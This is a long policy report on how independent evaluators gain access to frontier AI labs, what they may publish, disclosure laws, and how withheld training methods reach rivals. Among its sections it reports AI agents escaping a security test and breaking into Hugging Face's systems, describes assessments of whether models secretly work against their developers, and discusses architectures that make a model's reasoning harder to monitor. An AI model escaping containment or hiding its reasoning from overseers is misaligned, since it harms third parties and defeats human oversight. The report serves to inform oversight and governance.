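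An evaluator who can comment on redactions makes it harder for a lab to hide a bad result by calling it a trade secret. Such comments also help when the redactions are harmless. After the nonprofit METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions, which included details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said that none of them had affected METR's conclusions.

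Sometimes a lab decides beforehand which evidence an outside evaluator may publish. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence for a joint report on the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company. According to a METR post in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. When a company withholds the evidence for a conclusion, though, readers have to trust METR without being able to check that evidence themselves.

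### The negotiations of October 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, an arrangement called embedded evaluation. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

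In private, however, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the discussions. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control. They feared that evaluators' staff would take proprietary information to rivals or reveal it in their findings. One of the two sources said the parties had discussed having lab employees observe the embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the labs, said that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

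One person said that talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that "seeking significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions, which does not rule out that it described some. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models worked.

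OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It normally redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A right to redact can still be very broad if the lab alone decides what is confidential. Reuters had seen a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the lab's consent. Technology companies typically ask this of firms they work with, but most such firms do not have the job of warning the public about the company.

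Evaluators had set out their minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers. It asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers the company was developing.

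| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Its findings, without approval; it may publicly challenge Anthropic's redactions |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Much the same as the second tier |

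Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. It cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's own practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover. METR's terms are close to what Amodei promised. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights once the group has reviewed the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report. A right to redact would be enough to keep dangerous details out of such a review.

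Anthropic withheld model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information from METR. Withholding the architecture is the most troublesome, because some designs, like those Mikita Balesni warned about at OpenAI, hide a model's reasoning. An evaluator who cannot see the architecture has to look for signs of such problems in the model's behaviour.

### What OpenAI agreed in November

OpenAI's earlier terms were much more restrictive. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done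 so, although they expected more openness in future. These terms seem inconsistent with what OpenAI told Reuters about its practice in October, unless it was describing newer contracts.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, each would get access to what its assessment needed, such as source code, training data and partly trained models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Apollo's announced disclosure terms. Six Apollo staff would spend four months assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers. They would publish two reports, stating the limitations and any questions they could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion,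 but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Apollo also agreed to publish claims based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings. It would also keep out an accurate warning from an employee if nothing else supported it, though readers would still know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

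These agreements fall short of OpenAI's September pledge of employee-level access, as thezvi points out. The pilots are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That exclusion is serious because, according to California's Attorney General, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired that autumn said the terms would let it hide whatever it wanted. They have an obvious grievance, but the shortfall is clear from the terms themselves.

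### What the law lets developers cut

Evaluators get access by agreement, and the parties can change the terms. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. Some American states have gone further and passed laws on what developers must publish. California's SB 53 (Chapter 138 of the state's 2025 statutes, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*) came first, and New York then rewrote its RAISE Act to match it more closely.

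| Law | What the public gets | What officials or auditors get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of the risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Incident reports within 72 hours; regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Registration open; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
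| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | Similar to California, plus independent audits of compliance | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A summary of the training data; sometimes summaries of safety documents | Technical documentation on request; full safety documents from signatories to the code | In force for general-purpose models, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |

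New York's rule on redactions, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, closely follows California's. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction in the published version and keep the unredacted text for five years.

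This rule partly meets the demand that labs declare every redaction, but the developer initially decides which redactions are necessary and has to describe them only as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The rule also sets no date after which developers must disclose a trade secret, whereas Rosenbacke and colleagues wanted a stated period.

Much of what the American laws require developers to publish gives them little reason to cite trade secrets. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists some basic contents of a report on a new model, including its release date, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. These details would not help anyone copy the model. Redactions matter more for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must also publish a safety framework. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE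 Act* (2026), the framework must cover how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether to deploy a model and secures its weights. A description of security measures could help a thief, so redacting some of it would be reasonable.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the public would have seen a redacted safety plan and the Attorney General could have read the full one. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* adds that the state's homeland security division would have had the same access, and that an independent third party would have audited each developer every year. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, instead gives oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial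 Services. The developer must keep the unredacted text, but the redaction rule itself does not entitle anyone to read it.

If a lab keeps the text, investigators can at least request it, although they may have to fight for it. After the Hugging Face attack, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, and in November he sued the company under consumer protection and public nuisance law. His complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), accuses OpenAI of answering with blog posts, publicly available information and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". No court has tested the allegation, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

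New York may be better prepared to examine what developers file. It opened its registration portal in November, and its Attorney General set up a unit to enforce AI laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new state centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review the safety frameworks that companies submit. The centre has $55 million in funding. Its staff could be the qualified readers this view requires, if they see the full documents. Auditors in Illinois would need the full documents too, because an auditor who checks only the published framework could miss that a developer isn't following the parts it cut.

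The EU's AI Act distinguishes much more sharply between what regulators see and what the public sees. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request, with exemptions for some open-source models. The documentation covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training method and main design choices, the data, and the compute. OpenAI left nearly all of this out of the GPT-4 report. Officials must protect trade secrets, and the public gets only a summary of the training content. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

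The Code of Practice (2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, adds disclosure commitments for the most capable models. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each such model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information from them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

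On paper, the European rules come closest to full disclosure to a regulator. Officials can demand technical documentation on how a model was made, but they have to ask for it and understand it. The public may see less about safety than it does under Californian law, which makes developers publish their safety frameworks. In October 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The researchers in that story thought existing measures were not enough and wanted an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually become public.

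### Leaks through evaluators

The labs' main objection is that evaluators may leak what they see. METR tries to reduce this risk by letting researchers view only transcripts from models they are authorised to see and by allowing only approved software on its computers, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). These precautions are not foolproof. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

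Six evaluators add little to the risk of leaks that a lab already takes with its own staff, who may know much more and can leave for a competitor. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, had been at both OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026. Leaks are a stronger objection to an evaluator who works at several labs at once, since a casual remark could reveal to one lab what another is doing.

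METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few organisations can do what it does. If a ban on such work covered only individuals, METR could send different people to each lab. If it covered whole organisations, at least one lab would lose an experienced evaluator, and nobody could compare the labs from the inside. Having lab employees watch the evaluators would probably make staff less candid.

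Technology can protect both sides' secrets in some tests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the auditing nonprofit AVERI tested Google's Gemini without showing Google its prompts or seeing the model's weights. Both organizations approved the code before the encrypted prompts and the weights entered a protected part of Google's computers. The hardware certified which code was running, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. Google received a confidential report, and the public got no safety score. This method works for questions that a model can answer inside a sealed system, but it would not help an evaluator who needs to interview staff or read internal messages.

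### Dependence and trust

Evaluators can examine a lab only if the lab gives them access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". They may therefore soften their criticism without anyone asking them to.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is good evidence that a lab can influence what outside investigators see and publish. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report, and they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised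 the access they eventually received. But they also admitted that their wish not to deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

A reader commenting on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* pointed to a footnote in which METR disclosed similar limits. According to the reader, companies could silently leave the exercise at any time, and METR pushed back on redactions only when they crossed a "relatively high bar". METR stood by its conclusions but wanted clearer standards in future for what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public.

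Money is another source of pressure. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked who would pay evaluators. Donations can help, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But even a well-funded evaluator needs the lab's permission to get access. A law that gave evaluators a right of access would remove that dependence. Some members of Congress have proposed making developers submit their most powerful models to independent security audits. Government bodies can lose access too. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration stopped American labs from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

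Some employees may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. Balesni and Tomek Korbak believe that OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said former colleagues feared the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss him, staff who do not know which conversations are allowed will probably say less.

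Finally, the public has to trust the evaluator, because readers cannot check evidence they have not seen, even when the evaluator assures them that a cut was harmless. Declared redactions are better than hidden ones, but they do not mark evidence that was never written into the report. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no specific redactions to review in an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, because the company had summarised much of its evidence and left the rest out.

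Disclosure duties could also discourage labs from looking for problems. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR raised this concern in a 2025 note and suggested sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. That would make finding a fault less embarrassing, though a lab would still have to explain it to a regulator. Requiring certain tests would address the problem more directly, because a lab could no longer avoid a bad result by skipping the test.

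## How withheld methods still reach followers

Rivals can still learn methods that a lab shows to auditors but not to the public. They can work a method out for themselves, hire someone who knows it, read about it in the press, steal it, study the finished product, or train their own models on the product's answers. The case for withholding capability methods depends on these routes being slow or revealing too little of the method to matter.

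### Rediscovery

In September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. A standard Transformer passes each token through its stack of layers once. With recurrent depth, also called looping, a block of layers processes the token several times with the same weights before the model produces any output.

Other researchers already had this idea, which the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka traces to 2018 in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). About two months before the leak, he had also described Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model that runs its 22 layers twice, so it computes 44 layers but stores the weights of only 22. Raschka notes that its developers found further passes barely helped and made training much slower. A follower could therefore learn from a public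 report both what to try and how many passes to use.

Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, are a harder test of whether withheld methods spread, because OpenAI did not publish its training method. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, dates the company's first convincing results with this kind of training to mid-2023. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, and described its training method in a paper. Mark Chen, then a senior research executive at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. His statement is good evidence because a leading lab gains little by conceding this.

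However, DeepSeek had a clue from OpenAI, which had shown that the approach worked and had said at o1's launch that results improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. A follower must still pay for its own failed experiments and work without the leader's private data and settings. The cost of reproducing a method depends on what kind it is. Caputo expects many more companies to produce frontier models if progress stops depending on ever larger pretraining runs, which few can afford.

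### Hiring

New employees can bring knowledge that even a detailed paper would leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a failing training run. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers, including Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on GPT-4 and o1, and made Zhao chief scientist of its superintelligence labs. However, one person knows only part of a method and cannot bring the colleagues, software and computers that made it work.

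Labs can do little to stop departing researchers from taking what they know to a competitor. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, does not enforce agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. Trade secret law forbids employees from taking confidential documents or designs, but a researcher's judgment about what is worth trying is hard to separate from ordinary skill. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which has more freedom in Britain, kept some departing staff there from working for rivals for up to a year. As with delayed publication, some of what these researchers know will be out of date by the time they start the new job.

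### The GPT-4 leak

When OpenAI published its GPT-4 report in March 2023, one reader predicted that most of the missing details would come out within about three months, through inference or a leak. Just under four months after the launch, the newsletter SemiAnalysis described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network process each token. It put the model at about 1.8 trillion parameters in roughly 120 layers, trained on about 13 trillion tokens. It said training took 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips over 90 to 100 days.

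OpenAI did not confirm any of this, but the figures are consistent with each other. An A100 can do at most about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 25,000 of them could do about 6.4 × 10²⁵ in 95 days. The reported total is a third of that, which is plausible because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said OpenAI's best model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia made the chips, so he was in a position to know, but he may have been repeating the published figure.

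If the SemiAnalysis leak was accurate, rivals learned GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware and training compute, which OpenAI had withheld, but not its data filtering, learning rates or post-training methods. One reader had pointed out at GPT-4's launch that a plausible guess about methods is a poor basis for spending a billion dollars. Exact formulas would be far more useful to a competitor, and so would negative results, which might save it months or even years. The most useful information in the leak was probably that a mixture of experts worked at that size.

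### What OpenAI confirmed about Astra

The Astra leak contained much less. Fortune's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several OpenAI researchers criticised The Information for causing undue alarm. They said the company had limited its use of looping so that people could still read the model's reasoning, thereby acknowledging that it used some. Pachocki wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" and promised more details about the architecture later.

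OpenAI's formal account is less informative. The part of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on data and training covers diverse datasets and reinforcement learning, but not architecture. OpenAI admits elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. Two days after the launch, TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not confirmed a further claim that it had deliberately made the model's reasoning less visible to make the model more capable. None of these statements gave the number of passes.

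Sources also disagree on whether looping made Astra harder to monitor. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* says looping probably contributed, because a model that computes more before each token can write less down. Raschka instead attributes the change to Astra's general ability, since better models make fewer mistakes and need to write out less of their reasoning. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese version of his article, includes his comparison of two earlier OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody called Sol less interpretable for using fewer.

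A follower who read all this would know that a frontier lab had found looping worth using in its best model, but would still have to find out how to use it. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* collects published results that disagree. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 passes in training, while the largest looped model in the published literature, with 20 billion parameters, uses two. In one set of small experiments, ordinary looped models got worse between three and six passes and collapsed at nine. How much computation looping saves is also unclear. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computation, but Raschka says that Nanbeige's second pass nearly doubles the computation for a model of the same stored size.

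Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". This fear is reasonable, because rivals learned that OpenAI used looping but not how much looping it considered safe or how it had measured that. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. The capability idea became public without the safety limit, the reverse of what selective publication is supposed to achieve. OpenAI could have published the limit without its training settings.

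Trying to stop leaks also has drawbacks. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers, whom the company later fired, to unlock their personal phones. The researchers alluded to rumours inside the company that they had tipped off The Information, which they denied. If such investigations make staff afraid to talk to outside safety researchers, the lab loses useful criticism while guarding a design that was already in academic papers.

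### Theft

Thieves can take material that journalists would rarely get, including a model's weights. A follower with stolen weights has the finished model immediately and can learn its architecture from the files. But as with any open-weight model, the weights do not show how to train a successor.

Known cases have involved less valuable material. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early the previous year and taken details from discussions about its technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them in large clusters. Successful thefts may go unnoticed, so these cases are weak evidence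 of how often theft happens.

OpenAI says it now encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training, and restricts access to them. It gave the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks as the reason, but the same measures also protect the training recipe.

### Studying the product

Anyone who can use a model can test it. Soon after Astra appeared, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head". According to Understanding AI, an independent test found that Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing anything down were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If the next best model solved 20% of such tasks (odds of one to four), Astra would solve about 68%. This jump suggests that Astra does more computation per token, but more layers, more parameters or better training could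 also produce it.

The forum post on Astra's architecture goes further, with a guess that the model makes three or four passes. If SemiAnalysis was right that GPT-4 had 120 layers, twice that depth would be 240 layers, which Astra could reach by running a block of 80 layers three times or a block of 60 four times. But this rests on a leaked number, an assumed block size and one sentence from Pachocki that would be equally true if Astra were no deeper than GPT-4.

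Price and speed are even weaker clues. A model that runs every layer twice needs about as much computation per token as a model twice its size that runs each layer once, so a rival could not tell them apart by price or speed. The price also includes a profit margin or a subsidy that outsiders can only estimate. Purchases can be more revealing. Raschka cites reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Mac computers for reinforcement learning, which he thinks fits an effort to train models to operate ordinary software. A rival could infer from this where OpenAI expects progress, but not what tasks or graders it uses.

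Outsiders can occasionally measure a hidden detail exactly. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the width of two small OpenAI models from the answers of the company's paid service, for less than $20. OpenAI changed the service after the researchers reported the problem. Width is one of the least valuable parts of a recipe, and they did not recover the rest of the network.

### Distillation

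Distillation copies more of a model's ability than any other way of studying it. The follower trains its own model, the student, to predict the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. In the classic version, the student also sees the teacher's probability for each possible next token, and training minimises −Σ *p* log *q*, where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's. If the teacher gives one token 90%, another 8% and a third 2%, the student learns from all three probabilities. Commercial services usually return only text, so followers need more examples.

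Training a student model on a rival's answers passes on behaviour but not the training recipe, because many different recipes could have produced the same answers. A correct solution to an algebra problem does not reveal the learning rate, how the lab filtered its training pages or which experiments it abandoned. The student also needs to start from a capable base model, which distillation cannot easily supply. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers and found that people rated the results highly, but that the students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style and hardly improved on tasks missing from their training examples.

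A model can learn much more from a stronger model's written reasoning than from reinforcement learning of its own. For the R1 paper, DeepSeek trained one model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and another of the same size on examples that R1 had written, including the reasoning. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the first scored 47.0% and the second 72.6%. The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, which is most of the cost of the second approach, but a follower that trains on R1's output doesn't pay that cost either.

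This helps explain why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. At launch it showed users only a summary written by the model. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the ability to monitor the raw reasoning. Monitoring requires that a model be free to write what it is thinking, so OpenAI did not want to train the reasoning to look presentable, and it did not want to show users the unpolished text either. It acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

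Customers could no longer see where an answer had gone wrong, although they still paid for the reasoning. At the launch price of $60 per million output tokens, an answer with 500 visible tokens and 9,500 hidden ones (both counts are invented) would have cost 60 cents, including 57 cents for text the customer could not read.

The loss matters more for people who check models for misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI) states that reading a model's reasoning has proven effective for this, and investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on it. An outside researcher without special access sees only the summary and must trust that it omits nothing important. European regulators have a related problem. Companies that signed the EU's code must submit five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. TNW points out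 that inputs and outputs are all that remain when a model's reasoning is no longer text.

OpenAI could solve much of this by showing the raw text to evaluators and regulators in confidence. That would not work for looping, because the computation inside the loop never becomes text and OpenAI cannot read it either. Looping may also be harder to copy. Kahn notes that obscuring part of the reasoning makes a model harder to distil, so a lab worried about followers has a commercial reason to accept less oversight.

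OpenAI hid its models' raw reasoning, but DeepSeek soon let anyone read R1's reasoning and train on it. Within weeks, OpenAI was showing users more detailed summaries, though still not the raw text.

### Accusations against Chinese developers

In January 2025, the same week that Chen credited DeepSeek with finding some of o1's ideas independently, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. Both statements can be true, because a company can discover a training method and still use a rival's answers as data. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated, and in February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to Congress describing persistent, sophisticated attempts at distillation from China and Russia. According to a Bloomberg story translated by the Ukrainian outlet iPress, OpenAI wrote that people should judge DeepSeek's next model in light of the company's continuing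 efforts to free-ride on American labs.

In a more detailed claim that month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about 5% of what GPT-3 trained on and a little over 0.1% of the figure SemiAnalysis gave for GPT-4. That would be too little to replace pretraining, but a very large set of examples for post-training.

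DeepSeek addressed the earlier accusation in September 2025, in material published alongside a paper on R1 in *Nature*. It said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though its base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text from those models. The denial is plausible, since o1's raw reasoning was hidden, but it does not cover Anthropic's later claim. That claim depends on how Anthropic traced the accounts, and the three companies did not immediately respond to reporters about it. Bloomberg notes that critics of the American labs point out that artists and writers have sued the same labs for training on their work without permission. This is a fair complaint about the labs' consistency, but it has no bearing on whether the copying took place.

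By April 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were sharing what they had learned about preventing distillation, despite being rivals. This helps because a follower blocked by one lab can turn to another. Blocking accounts is also the main remedy, since suing a company in China is much harder than suing one in the United States. Bloomberg reports that American officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars in annual profit, and that distilled models often lack safeguards against misuse.

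The surest way for a lab to protect its methods is to limit access to its models. Anthropic released its Mythos model that April only to a small group of trusted partners, because it could find and exploit software flaws. Bloomberg noted that this might also hinder distillation, and that Anthropic was short of computing power anyway. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, expected labs to keep more of their best models from the public for a mix of these reasons. Restricting a model keeps its answers from followers, but also from ordinary customers and independent researchers.

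### Which instruments close which routes

Withholding, redaction and embargo mainly keep followers from learning a method the easiest way, by reading a paper. They have little effect on hiring, leaks and theft, which a lab has to prevent with contracts and security. They can limit distillation only if the lab also applies them to the model or its outputs.

| Route | Withholding | Redaction | Embargo |
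|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery | Slows it by removing clues | Slows it less, because the published part shows what works | Slows it until the paper appears |
| Staff moving between labs | Does not close it | Does not close it | Does not close it, though an employee's knowledge goes out of date |
| Press leaks | Does not close it | Does not close it; declared gaps show reporters what to look for | Does not close it, but publication ends the leak's value |
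| Theft | Does not close it | Does not close it | Does not close it |
| Studying the product | Closes it only if the lab keeps the product off the market | Closes little, though the lab can limit what its service returns | Does not close it if the product comes out before the paper |
| Distillation | Closes it only if the lab also withholds the model | Partly closes it, if the lab hides the raw reasoning | Closes it only while the lab delays the model |

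## How much time withholding buys

A follower usually matches a frontier result some months after the leading lab releases it. This catch-up lag is fairly easy to measure, but secrecy causes only part of it, because a follower may also have fewer chips, less money or less experienced staff. Suppose, hypothetically, that a follower takes ten months to match a new model and would have taken seven with the full recipe. Withholding the recipe then delayed the follower by three months. The case for withholding capability methods depends on this delay, which is much harder to measure than the total lag.

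### Measured lags

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and calculated how long before that day a closed model had first reached the same score. The average lag was four months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for the period since January 2023.

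The estimated lag between closed and open models depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model's central estimate to be higher would have made the lag six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The plausible ranges for these scores overlap widely, so Kimi probably counts as caught up under the 5% rule, but not under the stricter one. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs do not always release their best models.

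The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put recent open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI has fewer tests of this kind and treats them as weaker evidence.

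AISI warned against extending its results to other capabilities. It also said they do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more estimates from the autumn of 2026, both longer than four months.

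| Published by | What the test covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
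| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ too much to show whether the lag is growing. They also all measure the time from one release to another, so they miss any time a lab kept a result to itself.

### Outsiders copy GPT-2

At least two groups of students trained models as large as the full GPT-2 before OpenAI released its weights in November 2019. They had OpenAI's paper, but not its dataset or training code.

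An undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, who had never used a Transformer or Google's specialised AI chips, trained a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 1.5B. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, the student's own account, puts the work at about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and the cost at 600 to 800 euros. Google lent the chips for free. The student had to guess some details, including the learning-rate schedule and how OpenAI had joined separate documents for training, and used a different optimiser because the one in OpenAI's paper needed more memory than the chips had. The account does not compare the two models' scores, so it shows that an outsider could train a model of this size, but not that the copy was as good.

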